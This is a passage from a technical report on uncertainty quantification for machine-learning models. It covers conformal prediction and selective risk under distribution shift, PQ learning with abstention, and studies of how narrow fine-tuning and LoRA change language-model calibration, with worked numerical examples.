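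The theorem also assumes that the new distribution doesn't depend on the calibration data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) calls the case where it does "feedback covariate shift". This can arise when a laboratory uses a model's predictions to choose which molecules to test next. *CoFact* handles inputs that keep changing by re-estimating the weights during use, and applies them to the factual accuracy of language-model output.

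### When only the class frequencies change

Under label shift, classes become more or less common, but the inputs within each class look the same as before. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) with the weighted conformal method for this case. Each calibration item gets the weight

v(y) = new frequency of its class / old frequency of its class

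To decide whether a candidate answer belongs in the set, the system gives the new input the weight of that candidate's class. The shuffling argument then applies as before, with classes in place of inputs.

The builder needs the new class frequencies, and can estimate them from unlabelled inputs if the model's error rates within each class are known from the calibration data. Suppose an influenza classifier flags 90% of patients with influenza and 20% of those without it. In summer, it flags 27% of all patients. If a share q has influenza, then 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.27, so q = 0.1.

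The estimate becomes unstable if the classifier barely separates the classes. If it flags 50% of one class and 45% of the other, an error of one percentage point in the overall flag rate changes the estimate of q by 20 points. With rates of 90% and 20%, the same error changes the estimate by only 1.4 points.

The same weights can correct the model's probabilities. Multiplying each class probability by v(y) and rescaling the results to sum to one reproduces the correction in the first section's influenza example. This also repairs the ranking if the original probabilities were right.

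The label-shift correction weights each disease by its new frequency divided by its old frequency, and assumes that the disease's symptoms stay the same. If influenza has different symptoms in summer, the correction is wrong. A disease absent from the calibration data has an old frequency of zero, so it has no finite weight.

### Limits on the size of the shift

A builder who can't describe the shift may still be able to assume it is small. One measure of its size is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance between the old and new joint distributions of inputs and labels is t, no event's probability rises by more than t. A conformal set that misses the true answer at most 10% of the time on old data therefore misses it at most 10% + t of the time on new data.

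*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a version with weights, for data whose distribution may change from item to item. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) writes the bound as

set coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ_i w̃_i d_i, where w̃_i = w_i / (1 + Σ_j w_j)

The weights w_i lie between 0 and 1, and the builder must fix them in advance. The distance d_i measures how much the distribution of the whole sequence changes when calibration item i is swapped with the new item. It is zero for exchangeable data. The proof uses one swap at a time, and each swap can change the probability of a miss by at most d_i.

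Suppose 100 recent items have d = 0.02 and 300 older ones have d = 0.2. With equal weights, set coverage could fall by up to 15.5 percentage points. If the older items get a weight of 0.1, the most it could fall is 6.1 points. But the builder has to guess which items are closest to the new ones, because measuring d would require the new labels.

#### The effect on selective risk

Selective risk can rise by much more than t, because the same number of extra errors is divided by fewer answers. The following derivation is this report's own, not a published theorem.

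Let a fixed system have coverage c and selective risk r on the old distribution. Of all old inputs, it answers a share rc wrongly and a share (1 − r)c correctly. After a shift of total variation distance t, it answers at most rc + t wrongly and at least (1 − r)c − t correctly. Selective risk is highest when both limits hold with equality, so

new selective risk ≤ (rc + t) / [(rc + t) + ((1 − r)c − t)] = r + t/c

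This requires t to be at most (1 − r)c. For larger t, the bound is at least 100% and gives no information. The model, score and threshold must not depend on the new inputs, and r and c must be the true values on the old distribution, not estimates from a calibration set.

For example, a system that answers 500 of 1,000 inputs and gets 25 of those wrong has a selective risk of 5%. A shift with t = 0.05 can replace 50 inputs that it answers correctly with 50 that it answers wrongly. It then gets 75 of its 500 answers wrong, so its selective risk rises to 15%. Coverage stays at 50%, so monitoring coverage would not reveal the problem.

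| Coverage | Highest selective risk after a shift of t = 0.05, starting from 5% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 10% | 55% |

A builder can use the bound to set a stricter target. For selective risk to stay below 10% at 50% coverage after a shift of up to t = 0.02, the selective risk on old data must be at most 6%. A certified threshold can establish this, but the builder also needs a lower confidence limit on coverage.

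The bound describes the worst case and is often loose. In the previous section's mixture example, selective risk rose from 10% to 11.9% when 10% of inputs were foreign. The distance there is at most 0.1 and the original coverage was 80%, so the bound allows a selective risk of up to 22.5%. The bound's main weakness is that t has to come from outside knowledge, since unlabelled inputs can't show how the labels have changed.

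### Domain-shift-aware conformal prediction for language models

Estimating weights is especially hard for text, because two collections of prompts may share almost no sentences. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, therefore estimate them from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The method works as follows:

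1. Embed the labelled calibration prompts and a batch of unlabelled prompts from the new domain. The main experiments use 384 numbers per prompt.
2. Train a classifier to distinguish the two groups, and turn its probabilities into weights for the calibration prompts.
3. Give the new prompt a fixed weight λ, by default the largest weight of any calibration prompt, in place of its own estimated weight.
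4. Compute one weighted cut-off and use it for every prompt in the new domain.

Step 3 prevents a single unusual prompt from getting a huge weight and a set containing every answer, but small samples are still a problem. Lin and colleagues prove that the share of weight at infinity is at least 1/(n_eff + 1). With a 90% target and fewer than nine effective items, this share exceeds 10%, so every prompt in the domain gets a set containing every answer.

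They tested the method on 17 MMLU subjects, with six answer options per question. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs, using 16 open language models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. For every model, ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of the 90% coverage target on some pairs, and for several models it fell short on more than half of them.

Weighting raised the median set coverage for every model and reduced the number of pairs below 90%, though some pairs still missed the target. It also made the sets somewhat larger. The results looked similar with three embedding models and three types of classifier.

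The largest improvements came where ordinary conformal prediction had done worst. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the method adapts to the shift and doesn't just enlarge every set. It isn't strong evidence, because enlarging every set would also help most where the sets had missed many true answers. Coverage that is already 98% can rise by only two points. Comparing the method with ordinary conformal sets of the same average size would test the claim better, but the only baseline was ordinary conformal prediction at the same target coverage.

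The theorem guarantees set coverage of at least 1 − α minus a gap. As in the bound above, the gap is a weighted average of total variation distances, but here the distances are between score distributions and the weights can depend on the prompts. The gap is small if prompts with similar embeddings have similar score distributions and the calibration prompts with large weights lie close to the new prompt.

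Nobody can calculate this gap without labels from the new domain, so the theorem doesn't guarantee 90%. An easy question and a hard one on the same topic may have similar embeddings but very different scores. Even with perfect weights and an unchanged labelling rule, the gap may not be zero, because step 3 drops the weight that Tibshirani and colleagues' proof relies on. The theorem also concerns set coverage averaged over prompts, so it doesn't limit the selective risk of a system that answers only when the set has one option.

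### Known groups and several domains

If the new inputs come from the same groups as the calibration data but in different proportions, the builder can calibrate each group separately. Exchangeability within a group then gives the usual guarantee for that group, whatever the proportions. Thresholds can also be certified separately for each group. If every group's selective risk is below the target, the selective risk of any mixture of the groups is also below it.

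Certifying each group separately requires labelled data from every group and a way to recognise the group in use. For ten groups and an overall δ of 0.1, a Bonferroni correction leaves 0.01 per group. Certifying a 5% error target then takes at least 90 error-free answers in each group, or 900 in total.

Average coverage can hide a large failure in one group. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and Shi) reports a set coverage of 90% on patient data from several hospitals, but only 82% for a subgroup with few missing measurements. Calibrating each group separately removes the part of such a gap that comes from pooling different groups. It can't correct for a shift within a group, and it leaves fewer calibration items for each group.

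*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) also deals with known domains whose proportions change and extends the approach to limiting false statements by language models.

#### Multicalibration

In *Multicalibration*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed calibrating a model for every group in a large collection at once, including groups that overlap, such as patients over 60 and patients from one hospital. Their algorithm looks for a group and a predicted probability where the average outcome differs from that probability by more than a set tolerance. It corrects those predictions and searches again. Each correction lowers the mean squared error by at least a fixed amount, so the search must end.

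If calibration were exact, the previous section's limit of 1 − τ on selective risk would hold for any mixture of the groups. In practice, calibration is only accurate to within some tolerance, which matters most for small groups with few confident answers. The limit does not cover inputs that belong to none of the groups.

#### From known domains to a new one

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-Domain Generalization*, asked whether calibration on several known domains helps on an unseen one. Suppose 90% of patients with a certain mark on their scans have a disease at one hospital, but 60% do at another. A model that gives a 90% probability of disease whenever it sees the mark is calibrated only at the first hospital. Requiring calibration at both pushes the model towards features that have the same relationship to disease at each hospital.

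Wald and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about how the data are generated, a model calibrated on enough domains doesn't use such unstable features. In their experiments, training or adjusting models for calibration across domains improved performance on unseen domains. Calibration across the known domains doesn't protect against a feature that was stable in all of them but changes in a new one.

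A different kind of guarantee is possible if the new domain is exchangeable with the known ones, like another hospital drawn from the same large group. Suppose a builder has equally large labelled samples from 19 domains. For each domain, the builder finds the lowest threshold at which the sample meets the risk target and still meets it at every stricter threshold. The highest of these 19 thresholds has at least a 95% chance of meeting the target on a sample of the same size from a new domain, because each of the 20 domains is equally likely to need the strictest threshold. With only four known domains, the guaranteed probability falls to 80%.

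The number of domains matters more here than the number of items. Lawal and colleagues illustrate this with repeated measurements from aircraft engines. When one method was calibrated on whole engines that it had not trained on, its coverage for new engines was 96%. When measurements from the same engines appeared in both the training and calibration data, coverage fell to 90%, although the intervals looked more precise.

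### Adaptive conformal inference

If the true answer becomes available after each prediction, a system can keep correcting itself without any assumption about the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced this method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. The system starts at an error level α₁ and updates it after each input:

α_{i+1} = α_i + γ(α − m_i)

Here m_i is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, α is the target, and γ is a small step size. A miss lowers the level, which makes the next set larger. After N inputs, the share of misses differs from α by at most

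[max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ] / (γN)

Summing the updates over N inputs shows that the level changes by γN times the difference between α and the observed share of misses. But the level can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. When it is below 0, the set contains every answer, so it can't miss and the level rises. When it is above 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and the level falls. Since the total change is limited, that difference shrinks as N grows.

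With α = α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the share of misses is within 9.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 inputs and within 0.9 points after 10,000. A larger γ gives a tighter bound but makes the sets fluctuate more.

This guarantee covers only the long-run miss rate. A system that returned every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would also have a 10% miss rate. The sets may therefore miss much more often than that for a while after a sudden change, or on one kind of input, as long as they miss less often the rest of the time.

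The same argument works for a threshold on a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system raises the threshold by γ(1 − α) after a wrong answer and lowers it by γα after a right answer or an abstention. In the long run, it answers at most a fraction α of all inputs wrongly. Selective risk is that fraction divided by coverage, so it can exceed α.

This update needs labels only for the answered inputs. Many organisations send withheld answers to a person and release the others unchecked, so to use the update they would also have to check released answers.

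In one test, Lawal and colleagues applied an air-pollution sensor model trained before December to the following months. From December to March, one method's intervals contained the true value only 69–74% of the time each month. Feedback would have been useful here, but they note that it is still unknown how few labels an adaptive method would need to recover from such a change.

### PQ learning

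*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) shows that a system can learn under an arbitrary change of inputs if it is allowed to abstain. The learner has labelled examples from an old distribution P and unlabelled examples from a new distribution Q. The same labelling rule applies to both and belongs to a known class.

The learner outputs a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the following sum is at most ε:

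share of P inputs on which it abstains + share of Q inputs that it answers wrongly

The definition limits abstention on the old inputs, drawn from P, because no general limit is possible on the new ones, drawn from Q. If P and Q do not overlap, the right choice may be to abstain on every input from Q. The abstention rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance between the two distributions.

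The Rejectron algorithm first fits a classifier h to the labelled data. It then searches the hypothesis class for another classifier that agrees with h on the old inputs but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs still accepted. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two disagree and searches again, stopping when no such classifier remains.

*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) gives the proof. The true rule agrees with h on all the labelled examples. If h were wrong on many accepted new inputs, the true rule would be a candidate, so the search couldn't have stopped. Abstention on P stays low because the algorithm never rejects a labelled training example, and a region built from a few simple rules is unlikely to contain all these examples and still exclude much of P.

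Rejectron needs the unlabelled inputs because, if a system fixed its accepted region beforehand, an adversary could find one wrongly answered input and submit it repeatedly. Rejectron can detect the resulting cluster. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten lower-case letters and tested them on either repeated errors or a mixture of lower-case letters and capitals. A version of the algorithm that uses no labels to choose the accepted region had high accuracy, and most of its abstentions were on the repeated errors or the capitals.

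This generality requires more data. Let d be the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. With n labelled and n unlabelled examples, ε falls roughly as √(d/n), compared with d/n without shift. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, ε is 1% instead of 0.01%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable.

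The guarantee weakens further if no rule in the class is perfect. When the best rule has an error rate of η on both distributions, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions below a constant multiple of √η. Ignoring the constant, an η of 1% gives a limit of about 10%. For a large language model, d may be far greater than the number of labelled examples, which would make the bound useless. Rejectron must also search the whole class for the best-fitting rule, which is impractical for large neural networks.

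In PQ learning, ε does not directly limit selective risk, because it bounds errors as a share of all new inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning when the training data leave out some groups of people, since the system might abstain mainly on those groups. They recommend collecting more diverse data or, in some cases, not using machine learning.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the method to sequences of decisions, such as driving. The system imitates an expert and stops when one of several alternative policies, all consistent with the training data, would choose a different action. The learner receives the expert's actions in the old environment but only the resulting states in the new one, like dashcam footage without the steering commands. For deterministic policies, the amount of data needed doesn't grow with the length of the sequence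 if the total penalty for mistakes is limited.

### Why an arbitrary new domain requires abstention

When new yes-or-no questions come from a domain with no overlap with the labelled data, no system that answers any of them can guarantee a selective risk below 50% without further assumptions about the labels. Two labelling rules can agree on every old question and give opposite answers to every new one. The labelled old data and the unlabelled new questions are the same under both rules, so the system behaves the same way under both. Each answer that is right under one rule is wrong under the other, so the system's selective risks under the two rules add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more.

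To guarantee a selective risk of 10% under both rules, a system would therefore have to abstain on every new question. More old data or a better confidence score wouldn't help. Outside knowledge can eliminate one of the rules. Lawal and colleagues suggest using physical laws, such as a known limit on how a material behaves, or a few labelled measurements from the new conditions.

The SQuAD study showed that real models can still answer many unfamiliar questions correctly. But the evidence that they should answer those questions rather than abstain came from labelled tests on datasets from other domains, and an unseen domain has no such tests.

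The table lists what each approach requires. "Old" data come from before the shift and "new" data from after it.

| Assumption about the shift | Guarantee | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the inputs change, and the old data include every kind of new input | Set coverage of at least 1 − α with exact weights | Labelled old data; unlabelled new inputs to estimate the weights |
| Only the class frequencies change | Set coverage of at least 1 − α with exact frequencies | Labelled old data; unlabelled new inputs to estimate the frequencies |
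| Total variation distance is at most t | Set coverage of at least 1 − α − t; selective risk of at most r + t/c | Labelled old data; a value for t from outside knowledge |
| Prompts with similar embeddings have similar score distributions | Set coverage of at least 1 − α minus an unknown gap | Labelled old prompts; a batch of unlabelled new prompts |
| Known groups appear in new proportions | Target set coverage or selective risk in each group and any mixture | Labelled data from every group; a way to recognise groups in use |
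| The new domain is exchangeable with K known domains | A sample from the new domain meets the risk target with a probability of at least K/(K + 1) | Labelled samples from all K domains |
| One labelling rule from a known, simple class; inputs change in any way | Few wrong answers on new inputs and few abstentions on old ones | Labelled old data; unlabelled new inputs |
| None, but feedback arrives | Long-run share of misses close to α | The true answer after each prediction |
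| None, and no feedback arrives | No useful limit on selective risk unless the system abstains on the new domain | No amount of old data is enough |

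## How narrow fine-tuning changes a model's confidence

Fine-tuning can change how confident a model is in an answer without changing the answer, both on topics the fine-tuning data covers and on other topics.

### How confidence rises while the answers stay the same

Fine-tuning usually minimises cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. With two classes and a margin of Δ between their logits, the confidence is again 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), and the loss is

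- log(1 + e^(−Δ)) if the answer is right
- Δ + log(1 + e^(−Δ)) if the answer is wrong

The loss on a right answer shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. A model that already answers every training question correctly can therefore keep lowering its loss by widening its margins.

| Margin | Confidence | Loss if right | Loss if wrong | Average loss when 73% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
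| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 1.09 |

Doubling a margin of 1 raises the confidence from 0.73 to 0.88 without changing any answer. On training questions that the model gets right, this cuts the loss by more than half. On new questions, where the model is right 73% of the time, the average loss goes up because wrong answers now add more to it.

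If a fraction a of the answers is right, the average loss is log(1 + e^(−Δ)) + (1 − a)Δ, which is lowest when the model's confidence equals a. Cross-entropy therefore rewards calibration on data the model hasn't yet fitted. On training data it has fitted perfectly, a is 1, so widening the margin Δ always lowers the loss. The number of passes over the data matters because every example is new on the first pass, but the model may have already fitted the answers on later passes.

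The push towards wider margins weakens as the margin grows. For a right answer, its strength is one minus the confidence, so it falls from 0.27 at a margin of 1 to 0.02 at a margin of 4. Training for a limited number of steps therefore limits the overconfidence.

Suppose a system keeps a confidence threshold of 0.85 that was set before fine-tuning. It used to withhold answers with a margin of 1. If fine-tuning doubles those margins, the system releases these answers, and 27% of them are wrong.

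### What a single temperature can repair

If fine-tuning doubled every logit margin, dividing all logits by 2 would undo the change on every input. A temperature fitted on in-domain data helps on out-of-domain inputs only to the extent that they need the same correction.

Suppose someone fine-tunes a two-class model on medical questions and then uses it in four fields. Every answer has a margin of 2, and so a confidence of 0.88. The temperature fitted on medical questions is 2.

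| Field | Share right | Temperature needed | Confidence at a temperature of 2 | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 73% | 2 | 0.73 | 15 points | 0 |
| Law | 60% | 4.9 | 0.73 | 28 points | 13 points |
| History | 88% | 1 | 0.73 | 0 | 15 points |
| Chess | 45% | none | 0.73 | 43 points | 28 points |

The medical temperature closes about half of the calibration gap in law, but it makes the model underconfident in history, where it was calibrated before. In chess, no temperature can close the gap, because the higher of two class probabilities can't fall below 0.5.

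### Facts the model already knew

In the two-class example, if the model already answers a question correctly, training on it can only widen the margin. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such questions contribute to overconfidence in language models, using Llama3-8B and OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions on elementary science.

They first asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples. A question counted as known if the model's most probable answer was right every time, and as unknown if the model never got it right, even when they sampled its answers. Then they fine-tuned the model on six training sets of equal size, ranging from only unknown questions to only known ones.

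On the test sets OpenBookQA, ARC-Challenge (school science) and MathQA, ECE rose with the share of known questions in the fine-tuning data. Even replacing a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones raised ECE. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with three other models, with other fine-tuning data and with full fine-tuning.

The changes in accuracy and confidence during training fit the margin account. When the model was trained on known questions, its accuracy on OpenBookQA stopped rising after about 200 steps, while its confidence kept rising. Accuracy and confidence rose together when it was trained on unknown questions.

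Training on known questions also made confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Average confidence ended up above 85% for both. After 600 steps, the AUROC for telling them apart was 0.77, compared with 0.85 after training on unknown questions. Temperature scaling would do little to fix this, since it mostly preserves the order of the answers.

Training on unknown questions may also lower ECE by making the model less confident in its preferred answers in general. These questions were selected so that the original model's preferred answer is always wrong. When the model prefers a wrong answer by a margin of 3, the gradient that reduces this margin has a magnitude of 0.95, compared with 0.05 for the gradient that widens a right answer's margin of 3. Ordinary datasets aren't selected this way, so the comparison may exaggerate how much new facts help calibration.

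In a more realistic test, removing 25% of the known examples from the training data lowered ECE on ARC-Challenge but raised it on OpenBookQA. Accuracy improved as more known examples were removed. Wang and colleagues therefore keep the known examples and use a modified loss that limits the model's confidence on them.

### The size of the errors on OpenBookQA and beyond

The next table shows the ordinary case, in which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B with LoRA on the full OpenBookQA training set. ECE is in per cent. They fitted one temperature on OpenBookQA validation questions and used it for every test set.

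| Test set | Accuracy | ECE | ECE with temperature scaling | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (in-domain) | 84.8% | 11.2% | 9.9% | 96% |
| ARC-Easy | 84.1% | 13.5% | 10.4% | 98% |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.1% | 18.0% | 15.9% | 97% |
| MMLU business | 79.2% | 18.4% | 16.1% | 98% |
| MMLU culture | 79.5% | 17.6% | 16.7% | 97% |
| MMLU history | 77.6% | 19.2% | 17.4% | 97% |
| MMLU psychology | 73.5% | 23.4% | 21.3% | 97% |

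The last column is accuracy plus the ECE measured before temperature scaling. This sum is an upper limit on the model's mean confidence, and equals it if the model is overconfident in every group of answers. In that case, mean confidence was about 97% on every subject, and ECE doubled between OpenBookQA and psychology because accuracy fell by 11 points while confidence stayed about the same.

Temperature scaling helped surprisingly little, even in-domain. A high enough temperature would have lowered mean confidence to match accuracy on the validation questions, so the remaining 9.9% calibration error suggests that the fitted temperature was too small. The in-domain results for two other models look similar, with ECE falling from 20.9% to 18.9% on Llama2-13B and from 25.9% to 23.7% on Mistral-7B. These figures probably understate what temperature scaling can do.

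A better temperature would still have left the model overconfident outside the domain. If it had lowered confidence by about 11 points on every test set, the model would have been roughly calibrated on OpenBookQA but overconfident by about 12 points in psychology.

Applying a fitted temperature can also make calibration much worse. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model to write out its answers, fitted a temperature on those answers, and then applied it to multiple-choice tests. They measured confidence in a written answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which differs from the probability of an option letter.

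| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | ECE | ECE with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | OpenBookQA | 12.7% | 40.7% |
| HotpotQA | MMLU law | 28.8% | 21.4% |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | ARC-Challenge | 6.9% | 58.6% |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | MMLU law | 22.6% | 34.2% |

ECE rose on 11 of the 12 combinations of fine-tuning data and test set, all except the model tuned on HotpotQA and tested on law. On ARC-Challenge, the model tuned on medical questions was right 73.6% of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most 26.4 points of its 58.6-point ECE. The temperature had made a fairly well-calibrated model severely underconfident, like the model in the history row of the invented example.

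### What the missing starting point hides

Wang and colleagues give no ECE for the models before fine-tuning. Their results show that some training data lead to more overconfidence than others, but not that fine-tuning made calibration worse. The model with an ECE of 23.4% in psychology may have been just as overconfident before fine-tuning.

This is a realistic possibility because all their starting models had already been through instruction tuning, a stage of post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The best-known evidence that post-training can damage calibration comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, GPT-4's ECE rose from 0.7% after pretraining to 7.4% after post-training. Post-training is much broader than narrow fine-tuning, and GPT-4 is an old model, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

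In newer measurements, some post-trained models have large calibration errors even before narrow fine-tuning. Saeed and colleagues measured an ECE on MMLU of 34.6% for Qwen3-0.6B and 26.0% for Qwen3-4B. Averaged over six benchmarks, ECE was 22.0% for Qwen3-4B and 11.1% for Phi-4-mini, a model from another developer. They did not test the models before post-training, so we can't tell from these figures when the overconfidence arose.

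### Fine-tuning that reduced calibration error

Saeed and colleagues did measure the same models before and after fine-tuning, and ECE fell. They trained with LoRA on four tasks and added a penalty for drifting from the original model. The figures for shifted data are averages over the nine changed test sets described earlier.

| Model and test data | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with temperature scaling |
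|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, in-domain | 17.8% | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 0.6B, shifted | 28.9% | 12.6% | 8.7% |
| 4B, in-domain | 8.4% | 3.3% | 3.8% |
| 4B, shifted | 18.2% | 12.6% | 7.8% |

On the smaller model, fine-tuning lowered ECE under shift by 16.3 points and temperature scaling lowered it by another 3.9, for a total of 20.2. On the larger model, the two steps contributed about equally. The original models had no temperature scaling, so the comparison doesn't show how much temperature scaling alone would have lowered ECE. Someone deciding whether to fine-tune for calibration would need that figure.

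The larger model's accuracy under shift hardly changed (80.4% before and 80.1% after), so its lower ECE must come from different confidence scores. If it was overconfident in every group of answers, its mean confidence fell from about 99% to 93%. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 57.5% to 64.2%, which by itself closed part of the gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

Some test sets benefited little or not at all. On SciQ, a set of easy science questions outside the nine, the larger model's ECE rose from 2.0% to 3.4% after both steps. The model answered 98.2% of the questions correctly, so overconfidence could explain at most 1.8 points of the 3.4%, and the rest must be underconfidence. On the requests to a virtual assistant, the smaller model's ECE fell only from 18.9% to 15.3%.

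#### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because Saeed and colleagues compare fine-tuned models with their originals, while Wang and colleagues compare fine-tuned models with one another. Fine-tuning could lower ECE in both studies and still leave Llama3-8B badly overconfident.

Whether fine-tuning raises or lowers confidence also depends on the starting point. For example, a two-class model that is 99% confident and 91% accurate on new examples, roughly like the larger Qwen3 in-domain, has an average loss of 0.42. Lowering its confidence to 91% would reduce the loss to 0.30, so training with cross-entropy reduces the margins, at least until the model has fitted the training examples.

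Saeed and colleagues stopped after one pass over 1,000 examples for the larger model and 2,000 for the smaller one. Wang and colleagues trained on 4,452 examples from OpenBookQA and don't give the number of passes in their list of settings. If they made several, their model had more chance to fit the examples and widen its margins. This seems the most likely explanation for much of the difference, but neither study tests it.

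The known-facts account may be right that known examples cause more overconfidence than unknown ones, but they don't always raise it above the original model's level. The larger Qwen3 answered 91.1% of in-domain test questions correctly before fine-tuning, so it probably knew most of the training answers too, yet its ECE fell after fine-tuning.

The drift penalty is a less likely explanation for the improved calibration than its name suggests. It limits changes in the total probability the model gives to valid option numbers, in how the model spreads the remaining probability, and in which words it would produce at the start of a reply and after an answer. It doesn't directly limit changes in how probability is divided among the options, which determines the confidence score. In one run of the smaller model without the penalty, in-domain ECE was 6.6%, compared with 5.7% with the penalty and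 17.8% before fine-tuning. The penalty mainly preserved normal text output: 85 of 100 replies continued past the option number without it, compared with none when it was used. Saeed and colleagues don't report ECE under distribution shift for this comparison, so the penalty could matter more there.

The training data also differed. Training on four tasks with different subjects and numbers of options may prevent a model from basing its confidence on patterns specific to one dataset. One could separate these causes by fine-tuning separate copies of the same model on one task and on four, and measuring ECE before training, after one pass and after several.

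### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Biderman and colleagues found in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) that LoRA preserves more of a model's earlier abilities than full fine-tuning but learns less of the new task. The evidence on whether LoRA also protects calibration is harder to interpret, though one might expect it to because it trains far fewer parameters.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Challenge using LoRA and full fine-tuning. In-domain ECE was 16.5% with LoRA and 29.8% with full fine-tuning, while accuracy was 81.4% and 66.8%. These figures imply similar mean confidence, about 98% and 97%, so the higher ECE with full fine-tuning reflects its lower accuracy. On MMLU psychology, the fully fine-tuned model had an ECE of 40.2% and an accuracy of 55.6%. Such low accuracy suggests that the training settings were poorly suited to full fine-tuning, and better settings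 might give quite different results.

Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, found that smaller models were much more confident after full fine-tuning than after LoRA. Steele trained the models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average top probability was 0.96 after full fine-tuning and 0.76 after LoRA with a rank of 4.

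However, Steele used the same learning rate for both methods, to isolate the effect of the rank. LoRA usually needs a higher rate, so the models trained with it may have learned less. The losses support this. On sentence pairs where human annotators largely agreed, the loss of RoBERTa, a model with 125 million parameters, fell by 0.59 with LoRA and by 1.05 with full fine-tuning. A model that has learned less is likely to be less confident with either method.

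Steele's main finding is that with LoRA, the loss on pairs over which 100 annotators disagreed rose during training, even though those pairs were in the training data. With full fine-tuning, it fell. Steele attributes the rise to LoRA's limited rank, and argues that overconfidence can't be the main cause because full fine-tuning produced even more confident predictions without the rise in loss.

That argument is not conclusive. Full fine-tuning had fitted the contested examples, and wider margins lower the loss on answers that match the label. But if LoRA left many of these answers wrong, wider margins would raise their loss, as in the "loss if wrong" column of the first table. In that case, limited rank could explain why LoRA didn't fit the examples, and growing confidence could explain why their loss rose.

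The two studies' results are compatible, but they don't support a general rule. Full fine-tuning gave a much higher ECE on Llama3-8B with about the same confidence, and much higher confidence in Steele's models. Neither study trained both methods to the same accuracy before comparing them. A builder who can choose between the methods should train both to the same accuracy, then compare them on a test that includes questions from outside the domain.

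### When fine-tuning favours some answers over others

Fine-tuning can also raise the logits of some answers relative to others, which is different from widening every margin. Cross-entropy loss pushes each wrong class's logit down in proportion to the probability the model gives that class. A class that never appears in the fine-tuning data is always wrong, so every example pushes its logit down.

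In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned image classifiers on only some of the classes they could already recognise. Accuracy dropped sharply on the classes missing from the fine-tuning data. But the models could still tell the missing classes apart from one another, and their internal features for these classes had often improved. Accuracy dropped because the logits of the fine-tuned classes had become too large relative to those of the missing classes.

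Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a wolf a logit of 3 for "wolf" and 2 for "dog", so it answers "wolf" with a confidence of 0.73. After fine-tuning on dogs and other pets, the logit for "dog" rises to 5 and the logit for "wolf" stays at 3. The classifier now answers "dog" with a confidence of 0.88. A temperature of 2 lowers this confidence to 0.73, but the answer is still wrong. Adding 3 to the logit of every class missing from the fine-tuning data restores the right answer.

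Mai and colleagues found that such a constant recovers much of the lost accuracy. They call this correction calibration, although it aligns two groups of logits and doesn't by itself make stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The correction requires knowing which classes were missing, which is easy for a classifier with a fixed list of labels but much harder for a language model that can write any answer.

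#### A medical Llama and its general counterpart

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, September 2026) reports a similar tilt towards one answer in a comparison of the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on medical text. In one task, the models chose the definition of a medical term from five options. In the other, they decided whether a term in a patient's record was jargon that a layperson would be unlikely to understand.

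| | General model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, choosing a definition | 76.1% | 74.1% |
| Accuracy, recognising jargon | 58.8% | 53.1% |
| Jargon errors that only this model made | 197 | 368 |
| Of these, ordinary terms called jargon | 1 | 367 |
| Average margin on these errors | 1.64 | 3.04 |

The medical model did worse in medicine, although the difference on definitions is small enough to be due to chance. It was also more overconfident on both tasks, and its high-confidence answers were less accurate.

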